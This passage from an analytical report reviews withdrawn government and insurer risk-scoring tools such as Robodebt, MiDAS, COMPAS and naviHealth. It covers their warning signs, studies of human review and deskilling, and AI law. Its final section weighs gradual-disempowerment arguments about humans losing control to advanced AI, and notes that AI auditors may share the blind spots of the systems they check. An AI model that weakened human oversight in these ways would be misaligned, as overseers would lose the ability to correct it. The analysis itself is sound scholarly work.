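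| Illinois child-abuse score | 2015 | 2017 | New agency director | 2017 | Her decision |
| Oregon child-abuse score | 2018 | 2022 | Journalists | 2022 | Officials' decision after press reports |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | 2023 pilot | 2022 | Claimants' council | 2023 | Poor pilot results |
| Allegheny County score | 2016 | By 2020 | County staff | Still in use | |
| Insurers' credit scores, US | 1990s | By 2006 | State lawmakers | Still in use in most states | Bans in a few states |
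| nH Predict at UnitedHealthcare | 2019 | 2023 | Journalists | Still in use | |

The table omits bail and sentencing scores because no one withdrew them, although judges came to rely on them less. The Michigan date comes from records described by Government Technology. Those records show that officials should have known about a data-import fault more than a year before they ended the automatic findings.

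Agencies that chose to stop usually did so within two years of the first warning, while SyRI and Robodebt lasted five or six years until the courts became involved. Johnson and colleagues found a similar difference in their cases. In Idaho, lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to restore home-care budgets that an algorithm had cut. The courts may not have caused the delay, though, since disputes tend to reach them only when an agency refuses to back down.

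Money explains some of these refusals. According to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the state unemployment agency's funds grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. Australia had already counted Robodebt's savings in its budget. The Dutch student finance agency's checks also brought in money, but it dropped its profile in the year journalists exposed it. The profile had run for 11 years by then, so a quick response to a warning does not mean that a tool did little harm.

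Private warnings achieved little. Managers in Australia and at the Dutch benefits office did not act on their own lawyers' advice, whereas the reviewers of PATTERN published their findings. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), the full study of the 61 cancelled government projects, found that agencies had stopped 31 of them after putting them into use. Critical press coverage played a part in 17 of those 31 cases, and government reviews or legal challenges in 18. Agencies stopped only nine of the 61 after a pilot, when stopping is easiest.

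### Six possible warning signs

A good warning sign appears before serious harm and is rare among tools that work well. A low override rate does not meet that standard on its own. None of the cases includes figures showing a steady fall in overrides, and judges in Kentucky returned to their old habits over time. Charette cites an automated system for rating US veterans' disabilities. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings, even though it awarded considerably more than human raters would have. But federal parole examiners also followed their guidelines in most hearings, with no sign of a similar failure.

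Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that officials override, and *f* the share of correct ones that they override. Then

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An override rate of 2% can mean that the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch every error and override nothing else, or that the tool is wrong in 40% of cases and reviewers override 2% of recommendations at random. An agency can tell these situations apart by mixing in test cases with known answers, some with a deliberately wrong recommendation, and measuring how often reviewers override wrong recommendations (*h*) and correct ones (*f*). The software fault in Allegheny County was an accidental test of this kind, and screeners caught some of the errors but missed many.

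A fall in the time spent on each case is easier to measure. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, and most Robodebt cases took no staff time at all. But Kentucky judges took only a few minutes by telephone and still overrode most of the recommendations for release. An agency should record how long reviewers have a file open, separately for approvals and refusals, because software can approve a routine claim in a second without hurting the claimant. More time does not prevent every error, either. Charette describes a review of MiDAS which found that 85% of 40,195 fully automatic fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

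Michigan also cut staff before it knew whether its software worked. It laid off 400 people, a third of the unemployment agency's workforce, a year before installing MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan. The Dutch tax authority lost staff while it was investing in analytics. Oliver Wyman's *Belastingdienst* (2015), a consultants' review of its investment plan, suggested that predictive analytics could raise revenue and lower costs. A year later the junior finance minister expected 5,200 of about 30,000 staff to take voluntary redundancy, 400 more than planned, according to DutchNews.nl's *Almost one in four tax office staff want to leave* (2016). Many of those applying to leave were inspectors and accountants, who were already scarce. The departures were from across the tax authority and came after the harsh treatment of parents had begun, so they cannot explain how the childcare scandal started.

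None of the cases includes early staff cuts that turned out well, but successful cuts would probably have attracted little attention. To measure the risk, an agency can compare the number of cases its remaining staff could decide by hand each week with the number that arrive. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that agencies document the data and assumptions behind their expected savings, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

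Successful appeals that change nothing are a stronger warning sign. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned income averaging and about 114 that accepted it. The department challenged none of the 431. In May 2018, an internal recommendation advised against a challenge, warning that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". In Michigan, even the person who won an appeal might not benefit. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Blanche Jackson had successfully appealed a fraud finding, yet the state still said she owed $4,000.

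Health insurers also kept refusing nursing-facility care even though nearly every appeal succeeded. Every case with this warning sign, in which an organization keeps making decisions that are overturned on appeal, involved harm, but the sign appears late, after people have lost money or care. An agency can measure it by recording why each appeal succeeded and counting how many later decisions repeat the same mistake.

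Untested uses do not always end badly. Robodebt was a disaster, but the US Sentencing Commission's untested version of a parole score kept most of the original's accuracy. An agency can list every decision that a score influences, with the date the score was last tested for that decision, and then test any use that has no date.

The last warning sign is an evaluation that measures only predictive accuracy. Hoffman and Beck mainly tested how well the Salient Factor Score predicted outcomes, and no scandal followed, perhaps because prisoners could see their scores and appeal. This omission matters more when a tool can influence the outcome it predicts, as naviHealth's estimates reportedly did. Virginia's scores sorted people by risk, but with no detectable gain in public safety. A fuller evaluation compares decisions made with and without the tool and tracks what happens to the people affected.

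### Why scandals dominate the record

Failures that became scandals are much better documented than tools that work without public controversy. Redden and colleagues found their 61 projects by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents, because few governments keep public lists of the systems they use. Johnson and colleagues drew on databases of AI incidents and chose cases with enough public information to reconstruct what happened.

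Suppose agencies adopt 1,000 tools and 50 of them fail badly. If journalists and researchers document 80% of the failures and 2% of the other tools, the record will contain 40 failures and 19 successes. About two-thirds of the documented tools will have failed, although only 5% of all the tools did.

This also affects the warning signs. Suppose agencies cut staff early in 30 of the 50 failures and in 190 of the 950 successes. The sign is three times as common among failures as among successes, but 86% of the agencies that cut staff early still have a tool that works. For most of the six signs, then, a single positive result justifies investigating a tool but not dropping it.

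The record also misses failures that nobody has noticed, so the bias runs in both directions. A better study would follow every tool that agencies adopted in a given year. The Dutch algorithm register could supply the list of tools if agencies entered all their systems in it.

### What makes a tool hard to drop

An agency can stop one use of a system and still depend on the rest of it. Michigan staff took over the fraud findings in August 2015, and a law signed in January 2017 required human verification, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. But the state kept the computer system. When unemployment surged in 2020, the system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for fraud, freezing payments for weeks or months, according to Bridge Michigan. Some of those flags may have been correct, but the delays suggest that the agency had too few people to check them.

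Laws and contracts can also tie an agency to a tool. The Bureau of Prisons cannot simply drop PATTERN, because Congress requires a risk assessment for everyone in its custody. Vendors can create the opposite problem by withdrawing a product before its customers are ready. A company's decision to stop offering a system contributed to three of the cancellations that Redden and colleagues studied.

Missing records, such as the old payslips that many Robodebt recipients no longer had, are harder to replace than software. Even with good records, an agency may need to trace which other decisions a score affected, as with the Dutch fraud blacklist. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an organization abandoned an algorithm already in use, it did not reconsider the algorithm's past decisions.

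### Evidence on lost skill

The most discussed recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The researchers examined only procedures performed without AI, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

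*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections to this study. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period when they used AI. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

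| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few procedures in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

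Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would make it easier to withdraw a tool. But even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so we can infer little from their results about people who have never worked without a tool, such as the screeners Allegheny County has hired since 2016.

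*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with a chatbot available and the other worked alone. Both groups then attempted three more problems without help. The chatbot group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the other group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and the chatbot could help weak participants pass that check.

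The second experiment excluded people based on a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. They chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so the results may reflect reduced effort more than lost skill.

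*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. People asked for more help when requests cost them less, and those who asked did worse once they had to work alone. The paper suggests designing systems that encourage people to try a problem first. A risk tool could do this by showing the score only after an official has recorded their own assessment.

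None of these experiments involved judges or caseworkers, and the evidence that professionals permanently lose skills by using AI is still weak. An agency that wants to know whether its own staff could manage without a tool will have to test them.

### A test of reversibility

An agency can run this test while the tool is still in use. Suppose a benefits office decides 50,000 cases a year. Each case takes 20 minutes with the tool and 60 minutes without it, and staff time costs $45 an hour.

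1. The office picks 2% of new cases at random, or 1,000 a year, and hides the score. Staff decide them from the file. The extra 40 minutes per case costs $30,000.
2. Experienced reviewers recheck 500 of these decisions and 500 ordinary ones, without knowing which are which. At an hour each, this costs $45,000.
3. The office compares error rates, time per case and successful appeals in the two groups.

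The test costs $75,000 a year, which is 5% of the $1.5 million in staff time the tool saves. If about 10% of decisions in each group are wrong, the office can measure the difference in error rates to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious loss of skill but not a slight one.

The office can use the time per case to work out its fallback capacity. If each employee works 1,600 hours a year, the office needs about 10 people to decide all the cases with the tool, but would need 31 without it. It could plan to recruit and train the other 21, or keep some of them on other work and recall them if needed. Each of the 10 current employees also decides about 100 cases a year from the sample by hand, which helps them stay in practice.

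Hiding the score could harm people if the tool is better than the staff. In child protection, a supervisor could check the score after the screener has decided and step in if a child seems to be in danger. Staff may also take more care with cases they know are part of a test, which could make the results too optimistic.

To test whether the whole office would function without the software, one team could switch it off for a week and see whether they can still obtain records and issue decisions. A random sample cannot show this. The office's lawyers would need to check separately whether a statute or contract prevents the office from dropping the software.

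The best time to start measuring staff skill is before a tool is adopted. Pedersen and colleagues could look for a change in skill because they had measured each doctor before the AI was introduced. An office that starts later can still find out how well its staff work without the tool, but not whether they used to do better.

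## Human review, courts and regulators as means of accountability

Laws on automated decisions often require a person to review the tool's output or make the final decision, but they rarely make an agency prove that its staff can catch the tool's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such laws, policies and official documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

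Green objects that people cannot reliably do the checking these rules require, and that the rules make faulty tools look safe. The rules also shift blame from the leaders who choose a tool to the staff who use it. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the department's system was wrong 96% of the time.

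### What the experiments found

For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen recruited people online in March 2019 to predict risk. In one setting, 1,156 participants estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. In the other, 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people whose outcomes the researchers knew. Some participants saw no score, and others saw a tool's prediction in one of five formats.

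The researchers scored each prediction as 1 minus its Brier score, so a perfect forecast earned 1. Across all pretrial conditions, participants averaged 0.768 and the tool 0.803. About 32% of the defendants broke the terms of their release, so someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.78, slightly better than the participants.

Seeing the tool's prediction improved accuracy in every format except one, in which participants learned the true outcome after each case. The best results came from people who recorded their own prediction before they saw the tool's. But a reviewer also has to know when to disregard the tool. To study this, Green and Chen measured the tool's influence on each prediction as

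influence = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

where *p* is the participant's prediction, *r* is the tool's, and *b* is the average prediction of people who did not see the tool's. If *b* is 30%, *r* is 50% and the participant says 40%, the influence is 0.5. A good reviewer would let the tool have more influence when it was right than when it was wrong. Participants did not do this in any format. They also could not tell how accurate the tool was, or how accurate they were themselves, and they responded to it differently for Black and white defendants.

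These participants were not judges. They saw only the five facts about a defendant that the tool used, plus race and sex, so they had little chance of spotting relevant information it left out. The experiment is strong evidence that people cannot judge a forecast just by looking at it, but weaker evidence that an official with a full case file cannot.

Green also cites field evidence that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explaining a tool's output is a common remedy, but it can lead people to trust the tool more even when it is wrong. Green and Chen (2020) warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that people who see a risk score may also give more weight to reducing risk and less to other aims. Judges and law students have done so in simulated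 cases.

### When review works

Much of the evidence that people defer to machines comes from cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control rooms, where a person could find the correct answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people who forecast human behavior more often make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. They also describe research on erroneous sentencing recommendations in Maryland, which found that judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offenses but discounted those that were too harsh.

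The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County remains the best evidence for human review. Screeners there caught some of the tool's wrong scores. They also sent Black and white children's cases for investigation at rates that differed by 9%, compared with 20% under the tool alone. Green treats the county as an exception. How well review works probably depends on the information and time reviewers have, since the county's screeners had the original records, whereas Cigna's doctors had about a second per claim.

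Green's deeper objection is that agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. But a reviewer doesn't always have to predict better than the tool. A clerk who cannot forecast reoffending can still notice that a conviction on the file belongs to someone else, so review is much more promising as a check on facts and legal requirements than as a second forecast.

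*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases in which the tool is known to be wrong, and ensuring that overriding it does not damage their careers. NaviHealth's reported targets would not meet the second recommendation. Green agrees that better design could help but notes that training has not eliminated over-reliance in experiments.

Another proposal is to concentrate human attention on uncertain cases. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of doing this. The system can hide an uncertain prediction, so that the official decides alone, or show it with a warning. Both need a measure of uncertainty, such as entropy:

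*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimated risk. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 50%. If an office sets the threshold at 0.9, the system will single out everyone with an estimated risk between about 32% and 68%, including Daniel, whose risk is 60%.

Predictions are often less certain for groups that are rare in a model's data. If the system hides uncertain predictions, members of these groups will more often face a slower decision from an official working without a prediction, which could amount to unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom. Sargeant and colleagues therefore think that showing the prediction with a warning is legally safer than hiding it, but they are unsure whether the warning would lead to better decisions.

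Neither method would catch a confident mistake. A prediction can have high confidence even when it is based on false data, like the data in Allegheny County. Rare events would also be missed. If the base rate is only 2%, almost every estimate will fall far below 32%, so the system will single out hardly anyone for review, even though most of the people it labels high-risk are false alarms. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though its experiment did not test the reviewers.

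### State v. Loomis

The leading American ruling on risk scores in sentencing also relies on human discretion. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. They dropped the related charges, but the plea deal let the judge consider them.

The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated his risk as high on all three of its scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The company Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to be used to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still used them to argue for a tougher sentence, and the judge cited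 them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. Loomis received six years in confinement followed by five under supervision.

Loomis appealed, arguing that the score had denied him due process. The table summarizes the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's response in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

| Loomis's argument | The court's answer |
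|---|---|
| Northpointe kept the formula secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy | He could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, and argue that the score was wrong |
| The score described a group, so his sentence was not individual | A judge may consider a score alongside other factors, but it may not decide the matter |
| COMPAS took his sex into account | This made the tool more accurate, and he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex |

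The first answer is weak because Loomis could confirm that the report listed his 12 arrests correctly but could not see how much they had raised his score. Federal prisoners in the 1970s, by contrast, could see the points for each item.

The court let judges use COMPAS to help divert low-risk people from prison, to judge whether someone could live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision. It barred them from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that contains a COMPAS score must now list these limits and warn the judge that:

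1. Northpointe has refused to disclose how the tool weighs its factors.
2. The scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
4. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
5. The developer built the tool for corrections decisions, not for sentencing.

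The sentencing judge had not seen most of these warnings, but he said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court accepted this and upheld the sentence. Green finds the reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use a score that may only support the sentence a judge would have chosen anyway, and a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

Two justices who agreed with the result shared some of this unease. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She said the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She thought the court was wrong to turn down Northpointe's offer of a brief, because "the court needed all the help it could get".

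The ruling did not help Loomis himself, but its warnings apply to every defendant whose report includes a COMPAS score. The court did not require anyone to check whether the warnings affect sentences. The ruling also gave the tool a kind of endorsement, as Green's second objection would predict. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by the vendor, equivant, said the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS, while ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the court's concerns.

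### Race, secrecy and the case for better tools

The third warning drew partly on a ProPublica investigation, published in May 2016, of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that the tool had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black defendants who did to have received a low rating. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both descriptions can be true because, when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot have the same error rates for both and also indicate the same chance of reoffending. Amsterdam later faced the same conflict with Smart Check. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* reports that several research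 teams concluded that complete fairness was mathematically impossible. The dispute was therefore more about which kind of error a court should try to equalize than about the facts.

The law professor Christopher Slobogin defends risk tools in *Just Algorithms* (2021). He argues that judges already guess how dangerous people are, that nobody can inspect or test a guess, and that a good tool could identify people who don't need to be in prison. He says a tool must address the relevant legal question, be accurate for the people it scores, and be fair. He also opposes secret formulas.

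In *Punishing Risk* (2018), the law professor Erin Collins objects to the use at sentencing of risk tools designed for corrections, which she calls "off-label" use. A corrections officer who learns that someone is young and out of work can respond with training or treatment, but a judge may respond to the same facts with a longer sentence.

Slobogin and Collins would probably agree about much of what went wrong in Loomis's case, since COMPAS was secret, untested in Wisconsin and built for a different purpose. They disagree about whether a better tool would solve the problem. Virginia's experience supports Collins on one point, because even scores designed for sentencing did not detectably improve public safety there. Her criticism is less persuasive when a score can only reduce a sentence, as in the diversion of low-risk offenders, because a high score then deprives the defendant only of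 a chance at leniency.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. A company that produces scores could argue that the bank or landlord using them makes the decision. The bank could reply that its own staff make the decision and that it has no access to the formula.

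In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The agency then needs a legal basis for the decision, such as the person's explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards. The case concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and how scoring works in general, but said the weights were a trade secret.

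The test is based on how people use a score rather than who signs the decision, so it could cover some of the rubber-stamping that Green describes. But it makes the lawfulness of a score depend on each recipient's behavior. Two banks could buy the same score and use it so differently that producing it counts as a decision in one case but not the other. Judges in Kentucky overrode most recommendations for release, so it would be hard to describe them as drawing strongly on their tool.

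In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the person may see. Such a procedure would have let the judges in Loomis examine the formula without publishing it.

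### General laws in late 2026

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by imposing duties on developers and users before anyone complains. It classes as high-risk systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness or the risk that someone will reoffend, and those that price life and health insurance. Such systems need risk management, records and oversight by trained people with the authority to disregard the output or stop the system. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one, and people affected can ask for an explanation.

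These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for these uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, without weakening the oversight requirements. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated in October 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the changes simplify the duties of smaller organizations. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has merely bought itself time. The delay leaves people scored by benefits offices or lenders without these protections for another 16 months.

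The Act would also fail to cover some of the systems that did the most harm. It excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging and Cigna's list of approved diagnoses would probably not be covered. Car and home insurance are not on the Act's high-risk list.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses a broader definition that includes rule-based systems. Since 2020, the federal departments it covers have had to complete a questionnaire that assigns each new system an impact level from one to four, and to publish the result. At the two highest levels, "the final decision must be made by a human" (quoted in Green). The directive binds only the federal government, which also enforces it.

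Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024. That version required companies using AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters to assess its impact, give reasons for unfavorable decisions, let people correct their data and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human reviewer. Only the state attorney general could enforce it. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026, after businesses and the governor called for changes.

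Australia's reforms respond more directly to what went wrong in Robodebt. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024 and must publish decisions that reach important conclusions of law. This makes it harder for an agency to accept a defeat in one case and hide it. From December 10, 2026, organizations covered by the privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies any use of computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people. The Royal Commission also wanted a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and the government began consulting on the framework in November 2024.

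### Who can start a check, and who can stop a tool

These laws combine several kinds of accountability, which work very differently for someone who never learns that a tool has scored them.

| Mechanism | Who can start it | Can it stop the tool? | Does it reach people who never complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The agency, an official auditor or a regulator | Only if the auditor has that power or the agency acts on the findings | Yes, if the auditor samples all cases |
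| Public register | The agency that lists the tool | No | Only indirectly, by alerting journalists and researchers |
| Impact assessment | The agency or company, before use | Only if someone can refuse approval | Yes, if it leads to changes before launch |
| Right to reasons | The person affected | No, but it can supply evidence for a lawsuit | No |
| Liability | People harmed, or a regulator | Sometimes, through a court order or the cost of paying damages | Sometimes, through a class action |

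The right to reasons helps a person who already suspects a mistake. It protects others only if a court also examines the method, as the Dutch court did with SyRI. An agency can prevent that by conceding one case at a time, so courts need a way to rule on the method even after the agency has conceded.

Liability can force an agency to pay compensation, but usually late. It can also leave out many victims, as Michigan's settlement did, and taxpayers bear the cost. Large damages may still deter other agencies, but officials who don't expect to be in office when damages are paid have little reason to worry about them.

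Audits can find problems that nobody has reported, as Rotterdam's did. But auditors need independent access to the evidence, or they may end up protecting a faulty tool, as Australia's Ombudsman did with Robodebt. Staff are often outsiders' only source of information about a secret tool, and the reporting on naviHealth and Cigna depended on them. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends legal protection for whistleblowers because companies use trade secrecy to block scrutiny.

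Impact assessments come early enough to prevent harm, but the organization that wants the tool usually writes them. Green would also require an agency to justify the tool in writing, including evidence that the planned human review works. The agency could not use the tool until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic body had approved it. This would have exposed Robodebt's legal problem, because officials avoided putting averaging before Parliament. The requirement is a less certain safeguard when a tool is popular. The Netherlands had a law authorizing SyRI, and Poland had one for its job center profiles. Green's test also needs to compare the tool fairly with the existing human decisions, which may be worse and would remain in place if the tool were rejected.

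A regulator that can sample cases without waiting for a complaint, and suspend a tool that fails, would avoid most of these weaknesses. The AI Act comes closest, because national authorities will be able to investigate high-risk systems on their own initiative and order them off the market. How well this works will depend largely on whether those authorities have enough expert staff to examine decisions themselves, or have to rely on paperwork from developers and agencies.

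## How far the record bears on advanced AI

The safeguards that worked against faulty risk tools depended on people who could do without the tool. Hotline screeners in Allegheny County still heard the calls, naviHealth's employees told reporters about its targets, and Amsterdam's caseworkers went back to screening applicants themselves. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if AI could do the work of all these people. No case since the 1920s can show this, but the record bears on several steps in their argument.

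### The six claims against the record

| Claim | Does the record support it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees it | The second half only | Illinois officials sold paroles long before anyone used a score |
| People steer institutions by voting and buying, and because institutions need their labor | Yes | Kentucky judges overrode most recommendations for release |
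| Control weakens as machines replace that labor | In part | Robodebt removed the officers who had checked each debt |
| AI will pursue existing bad incentives more effectively | Yes | PxDx made it profitable for Cigna to refuse small claims |
| Trouble in one system spreads to others | Barely | The Dutch fraud blacklist affected both taxes and benefits |
| People could lose their influence for good | Cannot test | Agencies withdrew or corrected many tools |

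The fourth claim has the clearest support. The cost of a doctor's review had kept Cigna from refusing many small insurance claims, and PxDx removed that obstacle. A more capable system could remove similar obstacles wherever the cost of human work now protects people.

Car insurers felt competitive pressure to adopt risk tools, but no parole board or benefit office in the record adopted one to keep up with a rival state. This evidence is too narrow to show that governments will feel similar pressure to adopt AI, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. They reason that a state that relies on human officials could fall behind one that relies on AI.

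The record has many examples of weakened feedback and poor oversight, such as Robodebt's ignored tribunal defeats and Cigna's one-second reviews. However, people created these problems without advanced AI, so the record cannot show how much worse advanced AI would make them.

The record also contains evidence against a steady loss of human control, since judges in Virginia and Kentucky relied less on risk scores as time passed. Officials who do follow a tool may not have lost any control that matters. *Who's in Charge?*, which studies how people use AI models, treats deference as neither a problem in itself nor proof of disempowerment.

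California offers an odd example of trouble spreading between systems. The bail industry used its money to force a referendum on the state's bail law, much as Kulveit and colleagues would predict, but the result kept risk tools out.

### The step that no case can test

The central claim is that institutions serve people mainly because they depend on people. Kulveit's later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, calls human usefulness "most of the reason" that civilization suits human interests. Every institution in the record still depended on human labor and taxes, so none shows what happens when that dependence ends.

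States that live on oil revenue are the nearest real example of governments that don't need their citizens' work, but they still need soldiers and officials. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* points out that modern economies already support many people who do no paid work. If usefulness were the main protection, pensioners and severely disabled people should fare much worse than they do. One reply is that workers care about their relatives and still have the power to protect them. It is plausible that these workers would also have little bargaining power if AI did nearly all the work, but nobody has seen this happen. Another reply is that societies have sometimes killed or sterilized people they saw as a burden, even when resources were not short.

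The welfare scandals do not fit a simple version of the claim. Many of Robodebt's targets had been out of work, so the state was not relying on their labor. But Dutch childcare benefit goes to parents who work or study, and the tax authority ruined many of them anyway. The state's general need for workers did little to protect those families.

Laws and courts might protect people even if nobody needed their labor. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines this with a mathematical model of a strong party and a weak one. In the model, institutions can keep the weak party safe by making the strong one lose from conflict, but only while that loss stays large relative to what AI can produce. If a small group of people controls the AI, everyone else's safety depends on how much that group cares about them. Australia's government obeyed its courts over Robodebt,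 but the model does not explain why a government that no longer needed its citizens would keep obeying courts.

### Differences that cut both ways

Risk tools are narrow and change slowly. Burgess's method stayed in use for decades, and prisoners could check the federal parole score by hand. Some owners kept their formulas secret, but a court could have ordered them to hand over a list of factors and weights. A large AI model has no such list. Kulveit and colleagues warn that its decisions may be too complex for people to review without help from more AI.

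Current AI systems also work across many tasks, which threatens an office's ability to return to human staff in a way that risk tools did not. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it still had caseworkers. An office that also used AI to answer letters, hear complaints and train its staff would have much more to rebuild. Offices could begin to lose human expertise before the AI is ready to do the work, if fewer people train for it.

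Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may also help write the rules that govern it. In Australia, the first warning about income averaging came from government lawyers who had no part in running the calculation. If one AI system had designed the scheme, given the legal advice and calculated the debts, the same mistake could have passed through all three stages.

Other differences favor the newer systems. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26 because it could do nothing else. A system that can read payslips, or ask an employer for dates of work, could avoid most of the false debts this produced. It could also take account of the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example, if someone had recorded it.

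Auditing could also become much cheaper. Suppose an office makes 50,000 decisions a year and gets 5,000 of them wrong. If a human reviewer takes an hour per case and earns $45 an hour, rechecking every decision would cost $2.25 million. An AI auditor that costs $1 per case could do it for $50,000. If the auditor misses one mistake in five, 1,000 will go undetected. But if it tends to miss the same mistakes that the first system makes, and so misses four in five, 4,000 will remain and the office may believe that its decisions are sound. People would need to test the auditor on cases whose answers they already know.

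### Conflict and reversal

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, published *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of scenarios in which humans gradually lose control. He objects that these scenarios treat people as onlookers, with each loss of influence making the next more likely and nobody resisting. Past technologies, however, met organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023.

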